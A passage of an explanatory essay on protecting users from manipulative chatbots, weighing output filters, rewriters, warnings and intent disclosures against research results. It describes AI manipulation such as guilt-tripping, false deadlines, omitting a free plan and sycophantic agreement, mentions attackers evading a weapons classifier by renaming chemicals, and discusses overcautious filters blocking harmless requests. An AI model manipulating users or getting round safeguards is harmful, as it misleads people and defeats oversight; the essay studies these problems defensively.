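| Add the omitted facts | The original draft, then: "The price will be the same tomorrow. The free plan also sends reminders. You can close your account under Settings." | The guilt line, and a deadline that the reply now contradicts |

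Blocking a manipulative reply to a cancellation request removes every tactic in it, including guilt, but it also keeps the user from leaving. The company would still be retaining customers, now by showing them an error message. It should at least add a link to the page where they can close their accounts.

Generating again works only if the model can produce a better reply in the same conversation. Let *m* be the share of its drafts that are manipulative, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. If the software keeps generating drafts until one passes, the chance that the user receives a manipulative reply is

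m(1 − r) / (m(1 − r) + (1 − m)(1 − f))

If the filter catches 80% of manipulative drafts and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, the chance that the reply finally sent is manipulative is about 5% when a fifth of the drafts are manipulative. The chance rises to 65% when nine-tenths of the drafts are manipulative, because the software keeps generating them until the filter misses one. It is better to make the second attempt with a different model, or without the operator's sales instructions, and to stop after two or three failures.

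Choosing among several drafts has a related weakness, because the program that ranks them will favour manipulation it doesn't detect, just as the judge in the retraining example rewarded apparent concern. The drafts may also all share a fault. If each has a 20% chance of mentioning the free plan, all four drafts will leave it out about 41% of the time. Writing four drafts of every reply would roughly quadruple the cost of generating text, but doing so only in the 1.4% of conversations that the medium-threshold monitor flags would raise the cost by about 4%.

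Removing or rewriting passages can make the draft less offensive without making it honest. Like a monitor, the filter needs access to the price list to recognise the false deadline or supply the missing facts.

The best reply here would be, "You can close your account under Settings. If you'd rather keep it, the free plan sends the same bill reminders as the paid one." An employee could write those two sentences once, and the filter could show them whenever it flags a reply to a cancellation request. Fixed text like this suits questions that thousands of people ask in the same way, but it wouldn't help someone describing a quarrel with her brother.

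### Why filters suit forbidden content better

Context matters more in judging whether a reply is manipulative than in judging whether it is dangerous. "Don't give up now" may comfort someone who has missed one debt payment but pressure someone who is trying to cancel. Instructions for making a nerve agent, by contrast, are dangerous in nearly any conversation.

Filters for weapons content also need context. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could make the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which a classifier that checks only the reply might let through. The researchers replaced their reply-only classifier with one that checks the reply together with the user's request. A manipulation filter also needs the request, and often facts from outside the conversation.

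Classifiers for dangerous content now add little compute and rarely cause refusals of harmless queries. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's first version increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The newer version adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Most of the reduction in compute comes from a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model has already computed while writing. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier.

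These figures can't serve as a limit on how often a manipulation filter intervenes. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the invented chatbot has 5,000 manipulative conversations a day. A filter that intervened in 0.05% of all conversations would reach only 500 of those, even if it made no mistakes. To catch 80% of them, it would have to intervene in at least 0.4% of all conversations, eight times as many.

The training data would also be worse. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about which content is allowed. Written rules for manipulation leave more to judgement, as the low agreement between human labellers showed. The probe, which takes little compute, may not work for manipulation either. It works because the model's internal state differs when the conversation concerns weapons, and nobody has yet shown that the state differs as reliably when the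 model flatters someone to sell her something.

A flag for manipulation also calls for a different response. Refusing is right when someone asks for a nerve agent, but a user who asks how to close an account has made a legitimate request, so the filter has to replace the manipulative reply with a good one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers filters in its report on safeguards for advanced models, but focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy. OpenAI's monitoring of its Astra model for misaligned behaviour during tool use may be a closer comparison, because it also checks for bad behaviour by the model rather than the user. *Exstill* reports that, according to OpenAI, this monitoring takes significant computing power.

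### What a neutral rewrite leaves in place

No published experiment appears to have put a filter or rewriter between a manipulative chatbot and its users and then measured the users' beliefs. Smith and colleagues observe that research on AI manipulation has mostly described and measured the problem, with less work on intervening in live conversations. The available evidence, from studies of other kinds of text, suggests that softening a reply's language will often leave much of its influence intact.

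The most relevant of these studies, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed, rate their belief from 0 to 100, and discuss it with GPT-4. Belief fell by an average of 10.9 points when the model was told to argue against the theory with evidence, and by 11.6 points when it was told to inform people without trying to persuade them. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which reduced the fall to 3.8 points. In that condition the model relied more on stories and appeals to empathy.

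Rewriting a biased reply in a calmer tone may leave it just as persuasive if it persuades mainly through its selection of facts. But Costello and colleagues tested this only indirectly, because they changed the model's instructions instead of editing its replies, and the facts in their study mostly corrected false beliefs. The comparison also had only enough participants to detect a large difference, of about 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller effect of a neutral tone.

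Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, came closer to testing a rewriter. They had GPT-4o rephrase English and German arguments to evoke more or less emotion, and raters found that the rewrites kept nearly all of the content. In more than half of the comparisons, the change in emotion didn't affect which of two arguments people found more convincing. When it did, emotion more often strengthened an argument than weakened it, so removing it should sometimes make a manipulative reply less convincing. The study didn't measure whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

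A measured tone can even make a reply more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), detailed replies with a moderately confident tone shifted beliefs most. A rewriter told to sound neutral might well produce that combination. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that conservative Americans were more receptive to divisive headlines after a language model had rewritten the headlines to be less biased, and liberals were no less receptive. That is encouraging for newspapers with accurate stories, but it also suggests that users might be less resistant to the invented chatbot's sales pitch if it were toned down. The paper also warns that neutral headlines may work less well above articles that keep their original slant, and that the rewriting may have altered the headlines' meaning.

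Language models can also make text more emotional. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured emotional wording in essays before and after revision. Human revisions changed it very little, while models asked for general revisions increased positive wording by 37–54% and language associated with trust by 17–53%. Those models weren't told to remove emotion, so a rewriter with that instruction should do better. The company still needs to compare replies before and after rewriting, in case the rewriter replaces guilt-inducing wording with warm wording.

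Automatic scores are poor evidence for that comparison. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026), software softened 800 texts in two ways, reducing their emotional-stimulus scores by 13% and 19%. Both versions were harder to read than the originals. The larger reduction came partly from adding neutral text, which lowers the average even if every emotional sentence stays. The system also scored its own output, and no readers reported whether the softened texts affected them less. *Can AI Debias the News?* found that language models overestimated how well their own rewrites worked, so a company should test its rewriter on people.

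A suitable test would give each consenting participant one of four versions of the same biased advice: the original, a neutral rewrite with the same facts, or either of these with the omitted facts added. Comparing how much participants' beliefs shift would separate the effect of tone from the effect of leaving out facts. Participants who receive a neutral rewrite should also say how far they trust the adviser, because a calmer reply might make them trust the adviser more than they should.

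### The cost of wrong interventions

At the medium threshold from the monitoring example, a filter would alter 9,950 harmless conversations a day. That figure doesn't show which users would be affected most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in one set of chemistry problems and 26% in a harder, expert-level set. A manipulation filter would probably make most of its mistakes in conversations about grief, illness and family, where kind replies contain many of the same phrases as manipulative ones.

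Some of those mistakes would make replies less empathetic. "I'm so glad you told me" could manipulate a user into emotional attachment, or it could be an ordinary response to someone who has just described a bereavement. If the filter removes every such line, people in distress get correct but cold replies. The filter would also disrupt some role-play. A user might ask the chatbot to play her manipulative boss so that she can practise saying no, and the filter would remove the lines she needs to practise against. If she asked about a guilt-tripping text from her sister, the filter might block the explanation because it quotes the text.

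Rewriting errors are most serious in health advice. The warning "If you stop taking this suddenly, you could have a seizure" is frightening, but for some medicines it is true. A rewriter that removes appeals to fear could change it to "Stopping suddenly may cause discomfort", which dangerously understates the risk. The rewriter needs a rule that preserves factual statements of medical risk, and a clinician should check samples of the medical warnings it has rewritten.

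A cautious filter can also disrupt ordinary use, as Anthropic's weapons filter did. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards to send most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. It said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that all the safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. In August the company narrowed the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the older model by about 85% in its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users should then see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms or lab results. One founder told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

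Anthropic's broad block was clearly justified because a single missed request might help someone make a biological weapon. The invented company doesn't have that justification when the stakes are empty praise or a $20 plan. It also has to report improvements carefully. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes this partly to the company now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities. A company that stopped counting flattery as manipulation could report a similar improvement without making its filter any more accurate.

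The damage from a mistake also depends on what the filter does with the reply. Regenerating a reply unnecessarily makes the user wait a few more seconds for what is probably an equally good answer, while wrongly blocking it leaves her with no answer. The company can therefore set a low threshold for regenerating and a high one for blocking, except where failing to catch a manipulative reply could lead to someone's death.

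### Telling users that a reply has changed

A filter that secretly edits replies is itself a hidden influence on the user. She thinks she is reading the chatbot's advice and doesn't know that another program has changed it, or why. Removing a guilt trip is in her interest, but the same filter could remove a competitor's name or an unflattering fact about the company, and she couldn't tell the difference.

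Anthropic faced this objection when it released Fable 5. The model's safeguards openly switched biology and cybersecurity requests to another model, but secretly weakened replies to some requests about developing advanced AI. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the secret weakening to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, one calling it "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff". It then told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model and developers using its programming interface would get a reason.

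That case differs from the invented chatbot's, since Anthropic was deliberately giving users worse answers. Disclosure also didn't fully satisfy Willison (2026), who welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether. Still, the reaction shows that secret changes aren't acceptable just because they affect a small share of traffic.

A filter that silently removes guilt trips for months makes the chatbot look like a trustworthy adviser while the model behind it keeps producing them. The user may then rely on it for a larger decision when the filter misses something. This risk is a reason to disclose edits, although there is a reasonable argument against disclosing every one. Training and system prompts already shape each reply in ways users never see, and an author doesn't have to give readers a list of deleted sentences. A notice on every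 changed reply could also become tiresome.

The company could start by telling users, before their first conversation, that a filter may block or change replies, and why. That notice is probably enough when the software discards a draft and generates another from the same model. The company should show a separate short notice when it blocks a reply, switches to a different model or rewrites a reply in a way that changes its substance. If it adds facts to a reply, it should present them as its own words, for example "Added by our checking system: the price will be the same tomorrow."

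Outside testers also need to know about changes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the older model. Someone testing the invented chatbot for manipulation would similarly be measuring the model and filter together. The company's own reviewers also need access to the original drafts. If they read only the replies users received, the model could become more manipulative for months before anyone noticed.

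## Writing a warning that reduces the model's influence

Some manipulative replies will get past any filter, and a company may have to keep a model running while it looks for the cause. Meanwhile, it can warn users. A warning is quick and easy to add, but several that researchers have tested changed people's opinion of the chatbot without clearly changing its influence on them. The content of the warning seems to matter a lot.

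### Naming the machine or naming its aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an identity label with an intent disclosure. In the study, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, argued for a set position with facts, studies and expert opinions, and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The chatbot wasn't told which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to the notice.

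One group saw no notice. Another saw an identity label, which began with a card explaining that their conversation partner was an AI. They had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, and a banner then stayed on screen throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, part of its instructions word for word, and the fact that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. This group's banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

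Without a notice, participants moved an average of 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position. They moved 13.1 points with the identity label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The study's preregistered test ruled out any effect of the identity label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

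Earlier studies had also found that AI labels have little effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that conversations were about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. There is very little evidence that an identity label protects people from a chatbot they already know is a chatbot, though it may still be useful in a news feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote a post.

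Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research, to explain why the intent disclosure worked better. According to this theory, people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, but they use this knowledge only when they recognise an attempt. An identity label doesn't help them recognise one, because it leaves out the chatbot's purpose. Someone who knows the purpose can look for flaws in the argument.

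The participants' answers fit this account. On seven-point scales, those who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher than the identity-label group on awareness that someone had tried to persuade them, and 0.49 points higher on arguing back in their heads. But the researchers asked about both only after the final attitude rating. A person whose opinion hadn't moved might conclude afterwards that she had argued back, so we can't tell from these answers whether arguing back caused the smaller shift.

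The study has other limits. The disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal, and nobody knows which of these reduced the chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one persuasive style, on issues they chose because an earlier chatbot had changed people's opinions on them. Participants who had just read that a chatbot was meant to change their opinion may also have been reluctant to report that it had. Even with the disclosure, the chatbot kept about half of its influence.

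### "Sponsored" labels in a chatbot bookshop

A warning achieved much less in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

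Another group used the same persuasive chatbot but received a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. This was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the group without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.47).

The warning may still have helped. Each group had about 400 people, and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly a 12.5-point fall to a 1-point rise. The two groups also took part in separate experiments about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little weaker than one within a single experiment.

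Even with the labels, the steering was not obvious to participants. Salvi and colleagues asked them whether the chatbot had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the percentage of the products they named that were actually sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The average score was 17.9% without the labels and 35.1% with them.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with what the chatbot was telling them. The transcripts make this plausible. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but they also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly, and both of these predicted people's choices better than praise did. A label on a sponsored book doesn't alert readers to an unfair description of another book. The chatbots sometimes even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

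### Why the results differ

The two experiments used different scales, so they can only be compared roughly. In the bookshop, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 41.2 points above chance without the warning and 35.5 with it, so the warning removed about 14% of the chatbot's influence, or about 30% at the favourable end of the interval. The intent disclosure removed about 54%, with an interval of roughly 35% to 73%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

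One possible explanation is that the intent disclosure described how the chatbot would try to persuade people. The policy card gave the chatbot's position, method and instructions before the chatbot made any arguments. The bookshop labels marked exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, but not how it would promote them.

Naming the behaviour isn't always enough, though. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. A quarter saw no banner, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The table gives differences from the group without a banner in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

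| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief of having been in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.18* | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16* | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two longer banners made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. They didn't reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right or more willing to apologise. The intervals for this conviction reached −0.19 and −0.20, so the banners may have had a small benefit that the study didn't detect. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic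 models cause in political discussions.

These banners named the tactic but said only that the chatbot "may" use it, while the policy card stated what the chatbot was instructed to do in that conversation. The difference could matter because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. None of the four conditions used a banner such as "This chatbot has been told to take your side," which would have tested whether the difference matters.

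Sycophancy may also be harder to resist than argument. The policy chatbot made factual claims that a sceptical reader could dispute, whereas the sycophantic one mostly repeated people's own views to them. None of the banners changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. If the chatbot influences people by making them feel this way, knowing about it may not help them much, as Klenk's objection to disclaimers would predict.

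The kind of choice also differed. A participant who distrusted the policy chatbot could keep her old opinion, but a participant in the bookshop had to choose something. The researchers had asked everyone not to look the books up online, so she had little to go on besides the chatbot's advice. This difference seems to explain the results at least as well as the wording of the warning does, so a warning about a recommendation should come with some other way to compare the options.

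The stakes explain less of the difference in results. Participants' opinion ratings had no consequences for them, and the researchers paid for the books, which cost $7.40 on average. If people take warnings more seriously when something real depends on their choice, the bookshop warning should have worked better than the policy card. We can't tell from either experiment how a warning would affect someone about to take out a loan.

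The best way to distinguish between these explanations would be to test the policy card in the bookshop, with the chatbot's instructions to promote certain books and talk down the rest. Until then, the evidence for the advantage of disclosing intent comes mainly from one experiment about politics.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found another gap between what people think of a chatbot and how it affects them. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot in four conversations. In two of them, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt to them. Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals. Participants then rated it about 1.6 points less persuasive on a seven-point scale, but their attitudes moved toward its position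 about as much as before.

The disclosure always came at the halfway point, so its effects can't be separated from those of conversation order. The sample of 24 people was also too small to show that the disclosure had no effect on attitudes. One participant's comment suggests why such a notice might fail. The participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Wei and colleagues had told people what data the chatbot used, but not how to recognise the data's effect on a particular argument.

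If a company tests a warning by asking users how much they trust the chatbot, the warning could seem to work even if it doesn't protect anyone. The company has to measure how much the chatbot shifts users' beliefs or what users actually choose.

### What a perfectly rational user could do with a warning

Warnings might fail simply because people are careless or like being flattered. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a user with neither weakness would be safe. Their simulated user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. She is trying to work out which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she starts at 50% for each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

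1. She voices one of the claims, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot mentions one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whatever best supports the claim she has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
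4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

An unwarned user assumes the chatbot always picks its facts at random. Each reply then multiplies her odds in favour of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she becomes 99% sure of the false claim (odds of 99 to 1) once she has received twelve more replies for it than for the true one, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot. With a sycophantic one, each reply that supports the false claim makes her more likely to voice it, and so more likely to hear it confirmed. When the chatbot is always sycophantic, half the simulated users end up certain of the false claim.

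Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps but does not solve the problem. At least one of its two facts favours the false claim in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds, so it can usually support a mistaken user with a true fact. Even at π = 0.1, this truthful but selective chatbot misled unwarned users significantly more often than an impartial one did.

A warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it chooses them that way (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates it from the conversation. She is misled far less often than an unwarned user. But a chatbot that invents facts still misleads her more often than an impartial one when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she notices its constant agreement and stops believing it. A truthful but selective chatbot misleads her more often than one that invents facts,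 probably because selection is harder to detect.

In this mathematical model, the warning removes most of the danger, but the small risk that remains could still affect many people in a large product. A warned user with an accurate picture of the chatbot is right about 99% of the time when she first becomes 99% sure of something. Since she starts with even odds, she therefore becomes that sure of the false claim in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over all the values of π she considered possible. For an unwarned user, the figure can reach 1 in 2.

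The most important assumption is that the user learns about the claim only from the chatbot, and never asks a doctor or reads a leaflet. If she had a steady supply of independent facts, 60% of them favouring the truth, she would eventually find it whatever the chatbot mentioned. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model of the same problem, includes the genuineness of the user's sources among the factors that determine whether her opinion becomes delusional.

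The result also depends on the user stating her current opinion, which lets the chatbot reinforce it. When Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user said, unwarned users became confident in a false belief less often. The even starting odds and the 99% threshold affect how often this happens, but not which chatbots are more dangerous.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people can resist the chatbot's influence. This limit applies only to people who rely on the chatbot alone, because someone who phones a pharmacist has a source of information that the ideal user lacks. In other ways, real people do worse. Allan Brooks, whose long delusional conversation with ChatGPT was analysed by Adler, came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects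 of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people trying to discover a rule with a popular chatbot's help became more confident without getting closer to the right answer.

Warning users that a chatbot presents facts selectively doesn't tell them which facts it left out. If a chatbot never mentions a company's free plan, a warning about one-sided advice may make users suspicious, but a link to the price page would show them the plan.

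### When to show a warning, and how often

The policy card appeared before the chatbot had made any argument, and there is some evidence that a later warning has less effect. After choosing a book, participants in the bookshop could keep it or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests that they learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the earlier notice.

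People may respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which is called habituation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of their disclosure to weaken for this reason. How fast it would weaken is unknown, because participants in their study, the bookshop study and the study of sycophancy banners saw the warnings in only a single conversation. Someone who uses the invented chatbot every day would see a permanent banner hundreds of times a year, and would learn nothing new from it after the first few. The company could instead show her the full card before her first conversation, and again when she asks about prices, when she tries to cancel, or when the chatbot's instructions change. This schedule is a sensible guess that the company would have to test.

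A warning can also make users distrust good advice. If the company showed the warning "This chatbot may be manipulating you" in all 1,000,000 of the invented chatbot's daily conversations, it would be a false alarm in 199 out of 200. Some users would learn to ignore it, and others might dismiss sound advice about a debt. If the company showed the warning only in conversations that the medium-threshold monitor flagged, most warnings would still be false alarms, and 1,000 manipulative conversations a day would carry no warning.

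An intent disclosure largely avoids this problem because it describes the chatbot's instructions. "We have told this chatbot to sell the paid plan" is true in every conversation that uses those instructions, whether or not a particular reply is manipulative.

Such a disclosure can still weaken honest persuasion. The policy chatbot had instructions to rely on facts and evidence, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure whether the disclosure made people reject weak arguments more than strong ones. Participants who saw it also felt about 5 points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. That reaction is fair to a company that secretly told its chatbot to sell. But a health service using a chatbot to explain vaccination would also have to disclose its aim, and might lose some of the chatbot's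 benefit.

Another possible side effect is reactance, the often angry resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom to choose. It could lead users to reject a chatbot's good advice along with the bad, or to resent a warning phrased as an order. The intent disclosure did not significantly increase anger, which averaged below 2 on a seven-point scale in every group, so its effect seems to have come from more critical reading. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop after their debriefing as reactance, but people who learn that a recommendation was an advertisement also have a good reason to value it less.

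All of these participants were paid to stay, and those in the policy experiment had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could move on. Real users who read that a chatbot is trying to change their minds could close the window, which would protect them from manipulation but also lose them any help the chatbot could give. A plain statement of fact seems less likely to provoke either reaction than an order such as "Do not trust this chatbot".

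### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

Some warnings remind users at fixed intervals that the chatbot isn't human. New York requires companion chatbots to show such a reminder at least every three hours. The idea is that people who keep in mind that a chatbot has no feelings will become less attached to it, and so less open to manipulation.

There is little evidence that telling users they are talking to an AI reduces its influence. People who grow attached to chatbots generally know that already. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users considered these conversations emotionally significant even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), 54 people talked to a chatbot that did not pretend to be human, and their average loneliness score still fell from 33.5 to 26.8. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues,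 the banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured, including how cared for people felt.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot could do harm. They cite evidence that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, 2026). A reminder could therefore encourage a user to reveal more, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. It could also hurt someone who has no one else to talk to, by telling her that her one source of support isn't a person. Campos-Castillo told Higley that this might increase the risk of suicidal thoughts for some vulnerable people (*Ask the expert*, 2026).

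Their paper is an opinion piece that draws on earlier studies, and it does not report an experiment in which reminders harmed anyone. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends the opposite. It found lower well-being among people who disclosed more to companion chatbots, and it advises telling users explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. Some users may need that reminder, since Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* reports that some people still perceive a chatbot as human after being told plainly that it isn't.

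Both sides could be right about different people or moments. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and less risky when the conversation isn't emotionally intense, and they want research on when to send or pause them. A fixed timer goes off regardless of context. If it were set to three hours, it would remind someone who has been talking all evening because she can't sleep, but never someone who asks a quick question about a bill.

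Lonely people use advice chatbots too. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often begins by accident, while people are using a general-purpose assistant for something else. The invented company could tell users once, before the first conversation, that the chatbot is an AI, and have the chatbot answer honestly whenever a user asks. If a user seems isolated or distressed, it makes more sense to stop the chatbot from claiming to miss her and to help her reach a person than to interrupt her with a reminder that the chatbot isn't one.

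### A weak warning and a better one

Suppose the invented company has found the instruction "Increase upgrades" in its chatbot's system prompt and the fake deadlines in its transcripts. Its first draft of a warning might read:

> This chatbot is AI. It may make mistakes or try to influence you.

Almost every user already knows what the first sentence says. The second presents influence as a kind of accident and says only that the chatbot "may" try to influence users, without explaining what it may lead them to believe or do. This gives them nothing specific to look out for or check. If the warning has any effect, it will probably lower their trust in all of the chatbot's advice.

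A better version would be:

> We have instructed this chatbot to sell you the paid plan. It has told some users that an offer was about to end when it wasn't. You can compare both plans and their current prices here. You can close your account at any time under Settings.

The opening sentence discloses the aim as a fact and makes clear whose it is, as the policy card did. The next sentence gives the user a specific tactic to recognise. The price page lets her check the chatbot's claims against a source the chatbot doesn't control, which the bookshop participants lacked, and it shows her the free plan if the chatbot leaves it out. The link to Settings lets her cancel without arguing with the chatbot first. The text contains no instruction to distrust the chatbot and nothing that would hurt someone who talks to it because she is lonely.

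The results on sycophancy suggest that this wording may do little to reduce the guilt line's influence on users. The company should remove that line from the replies instead of warning about it.

The warning also has to be true. If the sales pressure came from training and no instruction mentioned upgrades, the company couldn't honestly write the warning's first sentence. It could write "We have found that this chatbot pushes the paid plan too hard", but nobody has tested whether admitting a fault works as well as disclosing an instruction. Users can't check either statement, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If the instruction does exist, the company could delete it faster than it could design the card. The warning would then help during the hours before the change takes effect, or when an operator insists on using the chatbot to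 sell.

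## Showing users the tactics as the conversation runs

Someone who reads a warning before a conversation still has to spot the tactic herself, perhaps several replies later, when she is thinking about her debts. A transparency layer marks the tactic in the reply where it appears, explains its likely aim, and keeps a running record of the conversation. If the invented chatbot answers a request to cancel with "I thought you were serious about sorting your life out", the layer could label that sentence as guilt-tripping and add that the company has instructed the chatbot to sell the paid plan.

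### Adding the context a reply leaves out

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposed "defensive systems", AI models trained to check other models' statements and attach the context that readers need. Regulators could require them, companies could adopt them as an industry standard, or a charity could offer one as a browser plugin, which would work even if the chatbot's owner didn't cooperate.

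Tarsney decides what context a statement needs by imagining the reader in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to her choice and has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse in those conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs. The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because the reader isn't assumed to reason well. Researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they decide. Nobody can observe a perfectly rational person, so a standard based on one would make it easy for developers and regulators to substitute their own opinions for the reader's.

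Tarsney's test considers only the choice a statement leads to, not how the statement influences the user. The user who bought a plan because of a fake deadline would still have endorsed the purchase had she known all the facts, because the plan suited her. By this test, the chatbot deceived her about the deadline but didn't manipulate her choice, so a company that used only this test would miss cases like hers. The test is more useful for deciding what an annotation should contain, since applying it means identifying what the user doesn't know. In her case, the annotation would be "The price will be the same tomorrow."

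Tarsney suggests training a defensive system by rewarding annotations that bring people to the beliefs they would have reached after a long investigation. Tarsney argues that such a system could counter even a more capable manipulator, because leading someone to a conclusion she would reach anyway takes only facts and time, while leading her away from it requires hiding facts and keeping lies consistent. This argument seems weaker for a chatbot that misleads by selecting true facts, since it has no lies to keep consistent, and weaker still for one that uses guilt, which may not depend on any missing fact. Tarsney also accepts that a manipulator might need to succeed only once or twice. The proposal is philosophical, and the paper reports no experiment.

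### DISARM, screen by screen

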